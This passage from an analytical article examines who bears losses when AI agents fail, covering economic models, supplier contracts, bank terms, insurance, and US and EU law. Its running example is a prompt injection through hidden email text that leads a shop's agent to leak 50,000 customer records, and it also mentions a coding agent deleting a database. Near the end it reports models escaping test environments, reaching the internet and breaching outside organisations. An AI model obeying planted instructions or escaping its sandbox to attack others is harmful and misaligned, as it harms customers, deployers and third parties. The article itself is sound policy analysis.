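They also consider a rule that shifts liability to the developer if the operator checked the advice. This rule resembles Brown's and works better than plain operator liability in more situations, but a court has to be able to verify the check. The model also fits advice better than agents, because its operator reads the advice before deciding what to do, while an agent may act before anyone looks.

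In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) concludes that when one model provider serves several competing firms, safety doesn't change if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider. The provider raises its fees to cover the new cost, and everyone's investments and profits stay the same.

The two papers disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what the parties can see. Tsoy assumes that firms know how much the provider has invested and negotiate the fee and their own safety spending together. De Chiara and colleagues assume that the developer's effort is hidden. Hidden effort seems more realistic for agents, since vendors and deployers can see little of each other's precautions. So it probably matters who bears the loss.

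Tsoy finds that the provider may spend too little even when investment is visible, because its fees don't repay the full benefit. The same can happen with the 1,000 deployers. A company that already has limits gains only $10,000 a year from the vendor's repair. If the vendor raised everyone's price by that amount, it would collect $10 million, half the cost of the repair.

Regulators could impose safety standards instead, but it may matter whom they regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reports that weak rules can reduce safety if they apply only to the companies adapting an AI model, while suitable standards for both those companies and the model's creator improve it. Tsoy's model does not show this backfiring effect, and Tsoy attributes the difference to simplifications in the earlier paper's model, so the warning may not apply widely.

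In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) considers how the timing of access affects liability. A developer can give a new AI system to selected users for a while before attackers can get it. A long enough head start can justify full liability, but if delay has serious drawbacks, a shorter one with partial liability may be better.

### Shared disasters, outsiders and empty pockets

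The example treats breaches as separate events, about twenty a year. A flaw in a shared component could instead affect every deployer at once. If there were a 2% chance each year that all 1,000 deployers would lose $10 million together, the average cost would still be $200 million a year, but a year in which it happened would cost $10 billion.

A vendor worth $1 billion could pay only a tenth of a $10 billion loss, so its expected bill would be $20 million a year even if the law made it liable for everything. Halving that bill would save it $10 million, so it would not spend $20 million on the repair. If every deployer applied limits, the same disaster would cost $1 billion, which the vendor could just about pay.

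Chen and Hua study AI that could cause more harm than anyone can pay for. They find that liability can't produce the best outcome when developers could direct research at extreme risks, and that regulation limiting those risks can work better. Deployers can run out of money too. De Chiara and colleagues cite Hay and Spier's finding that making a manufacturer pay whatever its customers can't may be desirable.

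The example also assumes that deployers bear the whole loss, but when a shop's agent leaks the customer list, the customers suffer much of the harm. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deployers spend too little on checking their agents when they bear only part of the cost to society. Limits in the example cost a deployer $50,000 and prevent $180,000 of expected harm, so a deployer that bore less than about 28% of the harm would save money by not setting them. Leaving losses with deployers therefore gives them enough reason to take care only if their customers can make them pay for the harm.

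Most of these models also leave out the resource owner. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Delegation Rights*, come closest to including it by modeling a user, an agent provider and the platform where the user has an account. If the platform can block agents at will, users and agent providers invest too little in making agents useful, because the platform could block the agents later. If users can always let agents in, the provider spends too little on safety, because some of the harm falls on others. Zhang and Xu would protect access only for agents that meet a verifiable standard.

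A resource owner controls whether an agent gets into its platform and also affects how much deployers spend on limiting what the agent can reach. Suppose the 1,000 deployers each pay $50,000 to build their own limits because their database host sells only broad keys. If the host offered narrow keys that cut the cost to $10,000 each, deployers would save $40 million a year, four times what the vendor's repair would save them once limits were in place. None of the five liability rules would make the host do this. It would need a commercial reason, such as being able to charge for narrow keys.

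## What contracts and terms of service assign

Economists' liability rules determine who pays unless the parties have agreed otherwise, and software companies and their customers nearly always have. Before the shop's agent reads the email with the white text, the shop has accepted the model provider's terms, the database host's terms and the framework's licence. Together, these usually leave the shop with almost the whole loss.

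### What suppliers agree to pay for

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, with the MIT licence. Anthropic's terms cover businesses that use its models, including in products for their own customers. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, listed their effective date as 17 June 2025 when it reviewed them in May. LangChain and many other developers give away their code under the MIT licence.

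| | Anthropic | MIT licence |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty | Services and outputs come "as is" | Software comes "as is" |
| Most the supplier pays | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | Nothing |
| Excluded losses | Lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, and other indirect losses | All losses |
| Help with outsiders' lawsuits | Intellectual property claims only | None |
| Who answers for an agent's actions | The customer, for "all activity under its account" | The user, in effect, since the authors accept no liability |

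Anthropic's liability limits apply to claims for breach of contract, negligence and strict product liability, and to losses it could have foreseen. The same limits, including the cap, apply to the customer's liability to Anthropic.

The cap doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to defend the other side against an outsider's lawsuit and pay the judgment. Anthropic will defend a customer accused of infringing intellectual property through paid use of its models, but not to the extent that the claim arises from combining the models with other companies' technology, as agents nearly always do. In any case, customers who sued the shop over a leaked customer list would not be making an intellectual property claim, so Anthropic would not have to defend the shop.

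The shop might even have to defend Anthropic, because customers must indemnify the company against outsiders' claims related to the inputs or other data they provide. The cap doesn't limit this duty either. If people on the leaked list sued Anthropic, it could argue that their claim concerned data the shop gave the model. The shop could reply that the duty doesn't apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law or breach of contract. The two companies would normally resolve the dispute in arbitration, so other customers might never learn the outcome.

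Linear makes project-tracking software for developers and now offers AI coding sessions. Its *Terms of Service Changes* (2026), which apply to existing customers from 11 July, also make its liability cap mutual, where it used to protect only Linear. Under the same terms, Linear promises to defend customers against intellectual property claims, and customers take on a similar duty for material they submit. The mutual cap limits what Linear can claim from a customer, but it doesn't increase what the customer can recover when an agent goes wrong.

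Indemnities in agent contracts usually cover specific issues such as intellectual property and leave out stolen data, security breaches and damage to reputation, according to *Spotlight on agentic AI liability* by the law firm Bristows. The firm adds that suppliers are very likely to exclude liability for an agent's "erroneous actions" in broad terms. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (10 February 2026) warns that the customer may bear the full liability even if it configured the agent correctly.

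### How a cap tied to fees works

Suppose a deployer pays its supplier $60,000 a year, and an agent's failure costs the deployer $5 million. Of that, $4 million is lost sales and goodwill, and $1 million is the direct cost of investigating the failure and repairing systems. The contract excludes the $4 million, and the cap limits recovery of the rest to $60,000, so the deployer recovers at most 1.2% of its loss unless an exception applies.

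The deployer may well recover nothing, because it still has to show that the supplier broke a promise or a legal duty, and a supplier that provides its service "as is" has promised very little. New customers have even less protection if the cap is based on fees already paid. If the failure comes after two months, a deployer that pays monthly has paid only $10,000 and can recover no more than that.

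Clifford Chance points out that the excluded losses are often the ones a defective agent is most likely to cause. Its examples include profits lost on a mispriced product, fines for an automated breach of the rules, and a database deleted by a coding agent, which is what happened to PocketOS.

Caps also weaken the vendor's reason to repair its component. In the example of 1,000 deployers, about 20 companies a year suffer a compromise, costing each $10 million. If every deployer pays $60,000 in fees and can claim up to the cap, the vendor owes at most $1.2 million a year. Halving the number of compromises would save it $600,000, while the repair costs $20 million. The vendor might still make the repair to protect its reputation or win customers, but damages give it almost no reason to. A contract like this has nearly the same effect as the rule under which deployers bear all losses.

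### Whether the caps are fair

Vendors' best argument for limiting their liability is that full compensation would raise prices. Without limits on access, each of those deployers faces an average loss of $200,000 a year, so a vendor that promised to cover it in full would have to charge at least $260,000 for the $60,000 product. Many customers would rather pay less and manage the risk themselves. Anthropic's customers formally agree to this trade by accepting that the liability limits are "an essential basis of the bargain".

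Vendors also don't know what they would be insuring, since a recipe company may use a model to sort recipes while a hospital uses it to handle medical records. Without a cap on liability, a vendor would have to investigate each customer's business or charge the recipe company for the hospital's risk. The customer also chooses which key the agent gets, and so how much it can access. If the vendor paid for every loss, customers who limit their agents' access would help pay for leaks at those who don't.

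These are good reasons to have a cap, but not necessarily to tie it to fees. Fees mostly reflect how much a customer uses a model, which is a poor measure of what the agent can damage. The shop might send only a few cheap requests a day and still expose 50,000 records.

The price argument also depends on customers having a choice. Clifford Chance thinks companies that buy bespoke agents or pay substantial sums can often negotiate better terms, but buyers of off-the-shelf tools may not be able to. A small shop can't pay an extra $5,000 for a higher cap if nobody offers one. It also can't judge whether the standard price is fair, because it has no practical way to inspect the model's training or the provider's security.

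The same lack of information makes it harder to claim even the capped amount. Clifford Chance notes that older technology contracts barely cover a customer's right to see logs, learn why an agent acted as it did, suspend it in real time or get the supplier's help with an investigation. Without that information, a deployer may be unable to show that the supplier was at fault.

### Who controls the agent and who answers to regulators

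Clifford Chance is most critical of the many contracts that make the customer responsible for obeying every law that applies to its use of an agent. The customer bears the consequences if the agent breaks the law, even though the supplier determines "to a large degree" whether the agent keeps to the limits the customer has set.

The supplier has this control only over limits written into the agent's instructions, not over those the database host enforces. The shop can therefore take some of this control away from its supplier if the host offers a key with narrow enough permissions.

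That won't help with harm an agent does inside its permissions. An agent that screens job applicants has to read their CVs, and it can reject people unfairly without opening any file it shouldn't. The employer must answer to a regulator or a court for the decision, but the supplier may be the only party that can explain it. In such cases, Clifford Chance is right that the contract separates control from responsibility.

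The firm recommends asking for AI-specific warranties, wider indemnities, higher caps and rights to audit and explanation, though it doesn't draft the clauses. Technology's Legal Edge, a law blog, describes an approach in which the parties would define "hard boundaries" for the agent in the contract, and different liability rules would apply outside them.

For the shop, such a clause might allow the agent to open only the current customer's record and write only to that customer. The shop would bear losses from anything the agent did within those limits. If the agent exceeded them even though the shop had followed the supplier's set-up instructions, the supplier would pay, up to a much higher cap than usual.

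The clause would work best for boundaries that the supplier's software enforces, such as an approval step in a coding tool. The supplier can test that step, repair it and check its records to see whether it ran. If a boundary existed only in the model's instructions, a supplier that accepted the clause would be insuring the shop against prompt injection, and would probably charge for that risk.

Another approach is to have a person oversee the agent. Technology's Legal Edge warns that a contract giving this job to the customer makes it less clear how far the supplier answers for the agent's errors, especially because customers can only spot-check. Anthropic's terms already make customers responsible for deciding when a person should review the model's outputs. A shop that checks one in fifty of its agent's emails has some oversight, but it would be unreasonable to treat the rest as approved.

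Clifford Chance expects suppliers to offer better terms as more companies adopt agents, as they did with online software. Until then, it advises customers with weak contractual protection to limit their agents' authority, keep the agents away from sensitive systems and have a person approve important decisions. A small deployer with no bargaining power may be able to follow only this part of the advice.

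### The banks' new terms

Resource owners also use contracts to decide who bears a loss. Citi (2026) added a section on third-party AI agents to its online user agreement in November. The bank cautions customers against using these agents, and if a customer gives one login details or otherwise lets it into an account, Citi will treat everything the agent does as "authorized by You".

This covers mistakes and unintended actions. It also covers actions that go beyond the authority the customer gave the agent, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law". If the login details leak from the agent, Citi also treats anything anyone does with them as authorised. Citi accepts no duty to investigate, even when the agent's actions conflict with the customer's instructions.

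Much of this was already in the agreement. Customers must not share their passwords, and Citi considers any access with their login details authorised. The new section leaves customers little room to argue that a misled or disobedient agent is different from a person who borrowed the password. How much of it a bank can enforce against a consumer depends on the law.

Other banks have made similar changes. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report of 18 November that PNC had changed its terms that day and Citizens had emailed its customers a similar warning. JPMorgan and Bank of America had announced comparable policies in October. The details for PNC and Citizens are less certain than those for Citi because they come from press coverage, not the banks' own agreements.

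Banks have a reasonable argument for these terms. When software signs in with a customer's password, the bank can't easily tell whether the customer asked for a particular payment, and it didn't choose the software. This is the access argument with the customer as the deployer. In June, speakers on a panel covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* still considered it unsettled how a bank could confirm an agent's authority and who should absorb the loss from the agent's mistakes.

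But the access argument is fair only if the customer could have granted less access, and the banks decide what access customers can grant. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports that customers can give certain outside services read-only access to their Citi accounts. That suits an agent that tracks spending, but a customer who wants an agent to pay only the electricity bill has no equivalent. In October Citi said it did not allow outside agents to sign in or make transactions, so a customer who goes ahead anyway has to hand over the full login.

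A bank could instead offer a permission that lets an agent pay only one company, up to a set amount each month. The agent could then get the electricity bill wrong but could not empty the account. Bank of America is working on protocols to establish who is liable for payments that an AI authorises, and it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Albu reports that the bank will keep its restrictions on agents until the protocols are finished.

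Citi's new section doesn't apply to agents that Citi provides. The exemption makes some sense, since the bank can test and monitor its own software and is better placed to answer for it, but it also gives customers a reason to avoid competitors' agents. Albu reports that lenders have told regulators they worry about agents moving idle deposits into products that pay more interest, so the banks probably have motives besides protecting customers from fraud.

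### What insurance covers

A deployer that can't recover its loss from a supplier may turn to its insurer. Insurers designed cyber policies mainly for break-ins. A typical policy pays to investigate a security failure, restore data, notify customers and defend lawsuits. It would probably cover the leak from the white-text email, because an outsider caused it, though an insurer could object that nobody broke into the database, which accepted a valid key.

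The PocketOS deletion is a harder case because there was no attacker. Some cyber insurance policies also cover accidental system failures, but others require unauthorised access or an attack. A deployer therefore needs to know whether its policy covers an authorised agent that makes a bad decision.

Other kinds of business insurance may not fill the gap, since some insurers have begun to exclude AI from them. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, produced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm arising from generative AI in general liability policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities. One of WR Berkley's exclusions applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. Wording that broad could leave a company uninsured for an ordinary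 billing dispute if an agent had drafted the invoice.

Some insurers have moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 Coalition, a cyber insurer, added wording confirming that its policies cover security failures caused by AI. In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. This cover is closer to what PocketOS would have needed, but the insurer has to agree beforehand on how well the tool should perform.

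Insurance could reward deployers more directly than suppliers' contracts do for limiting access. In the example of 1,000 deployers, limits reduce each company's average loss from $200,000 a year to $20,000. An insurer with evidence of what the limits block could therefore charge about a tenth as much, before its own costs and profit.

An insurer that pays a claim can usually try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, but it generally takes over only the rights the deployer had. If the deployer agreed to a $60,000 cap, the insurer faces the same cap. A flaw in a shared component could also leave the insurer owing all 1,000 deployers in the same year.

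## What the law assigns in the United States and the European Union

A contract binds only the parties that agreed to it. The 50,000 people on the shop's customer list never accepted the model provider's terms, so the provider's liability cap doesn't limit what they can claim. Whether anyone must compensate them depends, in the United States, mostly on tort law, which covers when people must compensate those they have harmed. Judges have largely developed it state by state. The European Union has new legislation on defective products that expressly covers software.

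### Negligence and a key that was too wide

A person who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

The customers could probably show carelessness most easily against the shop. Its agent needed only one record at a time, the danger of hidden text was well known, and a narrower key may have taken very little effort to set up. To show that the model provider was careless, the customers would have to name a precaution that a careful provider would have taken and this one didn't, such as testing the model against current attacks. The leak alone wouldn't prove carelessness, because even a carefully trained model sometimes follows planted instructions. The framework's maker is more likely to be held liable if it shipped a mail tool that could write to any address when a reply-only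 version would have been just as easy to build.

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened without the careless act, and more than one party's carelessness can count as a cause under that test. The attack exposed the whole list only because the model followed the attacker's instructions and the shop's key gave access to every record. The shop's excess access caused the loss of 49,999 records but made no difference to the one record the agent needed for its task.

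Whether the shop owed its customers a duty to protect their data depends on the state. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that an employer had to take reasonable care of the personal data it collected from staff and kept on internet-connected computers. A year later, in *Department of Labor v. McConnell*, Georgia's Supreme Court found no such general duty after a state employee accidentally emailed out a spreadsheet of thousands of people's details, an accident that looks a lot like what the shop's agent did.

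Defendants also tend to argue that the criminal caused the harm. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, rejects this argument when the defendant's conduct was careless because such a crime was likely. Attackers who plant instructions are a main reason to narrow an agent's key, so an attack of that kind wouldn't excuse the shop. The Pennsylvania court reasoned similarly about the thieves in *Dittman*. A quite different crime, such as a burglary by someone who found an address on the leaked list, might still be too remote for liability.

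### Comparative fault

Most states reduce a careless victim's compensation by the victim's share of the fault, but they differ on when the victim gets nothing. Suppose the shop loses $1 million, sues the framework's maker over the mail tool, and faces no other legal obstacle. The table shows what the shop could recover, depending on its share of the fault.

| Shop's share of the fault | California: no cut-off | Texas: nothing above 50% | Georgia: nothing at 50% or more | Virginia: nothing if at all at fault |
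|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $700,000 | $700,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | $400,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A jury has no formula for weighing a key that grants broad access against a carelessly designed mail tool, yet in Georgia the shop would recover $510,000 if the jury found it 49% at fault and nothing at 50%.

The shop's customers did nothing wrong, so no fault of their own reduces their claims. They may still collect less than they lost, because in many states each defendant pays only its own share. Some states also let the jury assign a share to the criminal, as Georgia's Supreme Court confirmed in *Couch v. Red Roof Inns* (2012). If a jury put 60% of the fault on the attacker, 30% on the shop and 10% on the framework's maker, a customer who lost $1,000 would collect $400 unless someone found the attacker. Other states make some defendants liable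 for the whole sum and let them recover the excess from one another.

### Purely financial loss

An AI agent's failure often causes no injury or physical damage. Under the economic loss rule, US courts usually do not award damages in negligence or product liability for a loss that is only financial. A company that has a contract with the defendant must rely on that contract, including any cap on liability. Where the parties have no contract, the rule protects a careless company from claims by everyone whose business suffered indirectly.

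This rule clearly covers the shop's lost sales. A deleted database, like the one PocketOS lost, is harder to classify, because courts have disagreed about whether destroying data counts as damage to property. The rule also has exceptions when the defendant broke a duty that exists independently of any contract. The Pennsylvania court used that reasoning to let the employees in *Dittman* pursue financial losses.

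The rule makes contract claims more important, and these can get past the opening stage of a lawsuit. Gross (2026), in *Del. Justices Clear Key Hurdle For Cyber Incident Recovery*, reports that in February Delaware's Supreme Court revived two suits against Blackbaud, a software company hit by ransomware. The court found that the insurers, which are suing to recover their policyholders' losses collectively, had adequately alleged a breach of contract. An insurer that had paid many deployers after one vendor's failure might bring a similar suit.

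### The maker of a part

US product liability has a separate rule for components. A component's maker is liable if the component itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially took part in integrating the component into the finished product, and the integration made that product defective. It isn't liable merely for selling a sound component to someone who uses it badly.

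For the shop's agent, the model provider would argue that it sold a general-purpose part and had no say in which key the shop attached. Whether the part was defective is harder to settle, because many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. The customers could cite a reply-only mail tool as an alternative design for the mail tool, but no known model always ignores planted instructions.

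The provider's position changes if its engineers helped design the agent. If they had recommended connecting the whole customer table, they would have taken part in the integration that made the agent dangerous. Supplying general documentation and a working connection probably wouldn't count as taking part. A platform-managed agent falls between these cases because the provider runs the harness but the customer chooses the data.

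The doctrine therefore separates flaw from reach roughly as the access argument does, but makes an exception for a supplier that helped set the reach. It has limited use for agents because courts disagree on whether software is a product, and because the economic loss rule applies here too.

### Delta v. CrowdStrike

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit against the security company CrowdStrike shows how these rules work together, although it involves no AI agent. In July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and sued in Georgia that October.

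In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue claims against CrowdStrike for gross negligence and computer trespass. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that she also allowed a narrowed fraud claim over an alleged promise not to introduce an "unauthorized back door". The judge relied on Delta's allegation that testing CrowdStrike's update on a single computer would have revealed the error. According to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the claims for product liability and deceptive business practices failed.

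Gross negligence is more serious than ordinary carelessness, and contractual limits on liability often don't protect a company against it. But according to Transportation Today, the ruling suggests that the contract will cap any damages. CrowdStrike's lawyer expects at most "single-digit millions of dollars", which would be less than 2% of the $500 million in dispute.

The trespass claim concerns access. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* quotes Delta's complaint that CrowdStrike installed the update without Delta's knowledge or consent. A deployer usually has to explain why it gave a component so much access, but Delta argues that it never granted the access CrowdStrike used. An agent vendor could face the same claim if an update gave its product powers that the deployer hadn't approved.

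CrowdStrike has blamed Delta's slow recovery on the airline's ageing computer systems, in effect an argument about comparative fault. The US government has closed its inquiry into Delta's disruption, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

The ruling decided only which claims could continue, so it doesn't establish that CrowdStrike was at fault. CrowdStrike's 2026 disclosure to investors, *Commitments and Contingencies*, still lists Delta's suit.

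Passengers who had no contract with CrowdStrike did worse. A federal court in Texas dismissed their class action in June 2025 because federal airline law overrides state-law claims related to airline services, as CrowdStrike (2025) announced. The Fifth Circuit (2026) affirmed the dismissal in May with a one-word decision. The outcome depended on a law specific to airlines, so it is weak evidence of how a court would treat the people on the shop's list.

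The law is less settled for agents themselves. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that legal experts doubt current US law is adequate, partly because it is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it is to blame. Lawsuits have begun to test this. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) also sees gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless told Congress that holding creators liable is the best way to guarantee safety. That policy works only if current law proves adequate or Congress fills the gaps.

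### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), which replaces a 1985 law, lets victims claim compensation from a product's manufacturer without proving carelessness. They must show that the product was defective and that it caused a kind of harm the directive covers. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*).

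A model on sale before that date stays under the old law, but may not stay there long, because the directive treats a substantially modified product as new from the moment of the change. A software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification.

Under the directive, software is a product whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system is its manufacturer. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is excluded. If a company builds a volunteer's mail connector into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, answers for the connector's defects. US officials proposed a similar division in 2023.

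When a manufacturer integrates another company's defective component, the two are jointly and severally liable, so the injured person can claim the full amount from either one. Whichever pays can seek a contribution from the other under national law. A manufacturer is also liable for defects in parts that others add with its consent, but it doesn't give consent merely by making a connection possible or recommending certain brands. A framework company that bundles a model with its agent is therefore liable for the model's defects, while one that lets customers plug in any model probably isn't.

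A shop that assembled its own agent might itself count as a manufacturer. The directive's definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use, and a business can put a product into service without selling it. Courts would have to decide how much assembly counts as developing. A shop that bought a finished agent would normally be only a user, and nobody can bring a claim against a user under the directive.

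### When a weakness is a defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the effects of other products that people can be expected to connect to it, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety. According to the directive's preamble, a security vulnerability can make a product defective. These rules support the argument that an agent's maker should have expected customers to connect the agent to private data.

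They also weaken two familiar defences. A warning alone can't make an unsafe product safe, so a provider can't avoid liability just by warning that prompt injection sometimes works. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

Manufacturers have a defence if the state of scientific knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. That defence seems not to cover prompt injection, which everyone in the industry knows about even though nobody can fully fix it. A model provider could instead argue that the public isn't entitled to expect complete resistance. It is hard to predict how courts would respond, but a provider that took every reasonable precaution could be liable in the EU and not in the United States.

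A component maker has a further defence if the finished product's defect results from that product's design. This defence is close to the distinction between flaw and reach. The model provider could accept that the agent was unsafe but blame the shop for designing it with access to every record. The argument is weaker if the model was also defective.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink when an outsider exploits the vulnerability, so the customer in the Georgia example could claim the full $1,000 if the directive covered the loss. A court may reduce the award if the victim was careless, for instance by not installing a security update. The shop's wide key wouldn't reduce the customer's claim, because the shop is a third party. The manufacturer might recover part of the money from the shop under national law.

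Victims also get help with evidence. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. A court can also presume a defect if a log that the law required the product to keep is missing.

### Who can claim, and for what

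For agents, the directive's largest limit is the kind of harm it covers. Only natural persons, not companies, can claim, and only for death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work.

| What the agent did | Claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| Cost the shop sales and the expense of notifying customers | No, because the shop is a business |
| Deleted a car-rental company's bookings | No, for the same reason |
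| Sent out the customer list | Not for the leak itself |
| Sent out the list, causing someone a medically recognised psychological illness | Possibly, if a defect caused the illness |
| Deleted someone's family photos, with no backup | Yes, including the cost of recovering them |

The law treats mixed private and professional use differently for devices and files. A freelancer who uses one laptop for work and home can claim for damage to the laptop, but not for the loss of files used even partly for work.

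When the directive does apply, no contract can limit what the manufacturer owes the victim. Anthropic's cap of 12 months' fees would not limit a claim by the owner of the photos. A manufacturer that integrates a small software company's component can still agree not to seek reimbursement from that company.

Leaks of personal data fall under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. People can claim compensation, even without a financial loss, from the organisation that decides how their data is used, which here is the shop. The shop must use only the personal data it needs and secure that data appropriately. It escapes liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that an attack by an outsider isn't enough by itself to prove this. A supplier that processes the data on the shop's behalf is liable if it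 breaks its own duties under the regulation.

In the European Union, who is liable depends on what the agent did wrong. If it leaks personal data, the deployer is the most obvious party to pursue, and the breadth of the agent's access is strong evidence against the deployer. If it destroys someone's private files, the victim can claim directly from the maker. If it ruins a business, neither data protection law nor product liability law offers the business much, so liability depends on the contract.

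### Duties to prevent and report

Two further EU laws impose duties before anyone suffers harm. The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), and most of the rest is due to follow on 11 December 2027.

A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must give the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72 hours. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that an attacker can exploit, so a manufacturer might have to report a successful prompt injection against a covered product even if it would never get an entry in the CVE catalogue.

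From December 2027, manufacturers must also check that other companies' components don't compromise their products. If they find a vulnerability in a component, they must tell whoever maintains it and deal with the problem in their own product. The company that assembles a product must therefore act on flaws it didn't create, while the component's maker keeps its own duties.

The Act covers damage as well as flaws. Products must have secure default settings, expose as little as possible to attack, and limit the effects of an incident. A framework that ships with its approval step switched off would be hard to justify under those rules. If a product breaks such mandatory safety rules, a court hearing a compensation claim may presume that the product is defective.

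But the Act mostly leaves out stand-alone online services. It covers a coding agent that runs on a laptop and depends on its maker's servers, but may not cover a model that developers reach only over the internet. The manufacturer's duties also don't cover the deployer's choice of key.

The AI Act divides duties by role. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily "high-risk", the category that carries most of the obligations.

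| Role | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Document the model for companies that build on it. For the most capable models, also test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | Since August 2025. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the system resistant to attack | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system |
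| Deployer of a high-risk system | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs | The same dates |

An amendment in the summer of 2026 set the later dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only give the EU more time.

The EU's AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, but an agent's access can make it dangerous even when its purpose is mundane. A system that ranks job applicants is high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, its provider will have to make it resistant to tricks such as a hidden sentence in a CV, and the employer will have to oversee it. The shop's email agent probably isn't high-risk, so neither set of duties would apply, even though its key gives access to 50,000 records.

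Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes clearly separate roles and stable risks, and that these assumptions fit agents poorly. Each party depends on information from the one before it, and agents make the gaps in that information worse. Disclosure doesn't fully solve the problem of divided responsibility, because a database host could give everyone better information and still sell only keys that grant full access or none. The Act doesn't require the host to offer narrower keys merely because an agent uses its service.

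The AI Act also provides no compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Outsiders who signed nothing

All these rules are harder to apply when the victim has no connection with the agent. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) describes how models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, reached the internet and breached other organisations. No one had told them to attack those targets.

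Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, covers four such cases. The company was testing the models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration gave them access to the real internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. Its explanation therefore includes both a flaw and excessive reach, since a more careful model might have stopped and a properly closed test would have contained even a reckless one.

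The breached companies have no contract with the developer, so no cap limits their claims. They also had no part in choosing the model or its access. But a US company in this position faces other obstacles:

- **Intent.** The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires intent, which is hard to prove when a model acted on its own. The developer meant to attack a simulated target, and the law doesn't recognise intentions in a model. Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, cautioned that an agent could commit acts that count as crimes when people do them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", Stanciuc reports.
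- **Loss.** A private claim under that law also requires a certain kind of loss. *Tenth Circuit Broadens CFAA ‘Loss’ Beyond Technological Harm* describes a broad reading by one appeals court, but lists other cases that failed because the victim showed no technological harm or didn't explain what its investigation involved. A company that paid experts to find out what a model had done to its servers would have a better case than one that suffered only embarrassment.
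- **Negligence.** This avoids the problem of intent, since leaving a hacking test connected to the internet can be careless even if nobody wanted the result. The economic loss rule could still block the claim if the breach damaged nothing and cost only money.

In Europe, the product liability directive doesn't cover the victims, because they are companies. A developer could also avoid liability under it by proving that it had never placed the model on the market or put it into service. The victims would have to rely on national fault laws, or on the GDPR if their customers' data was involved.

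Regulators can act without a victim's lawsuit. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers the companies' tests. The exemption applies to testing before a model goes on the market, but expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. The companies could reply that they never meant to test in the real world, though that argument would help them less if the model was already on sale.

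In the United States, a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies in October to report incidents and repair any harm. Stanciuc quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A government warning doesn't give a breached company a right to compensation, though it may make a developer more willing to settle.

### When one company made the model and set its reach

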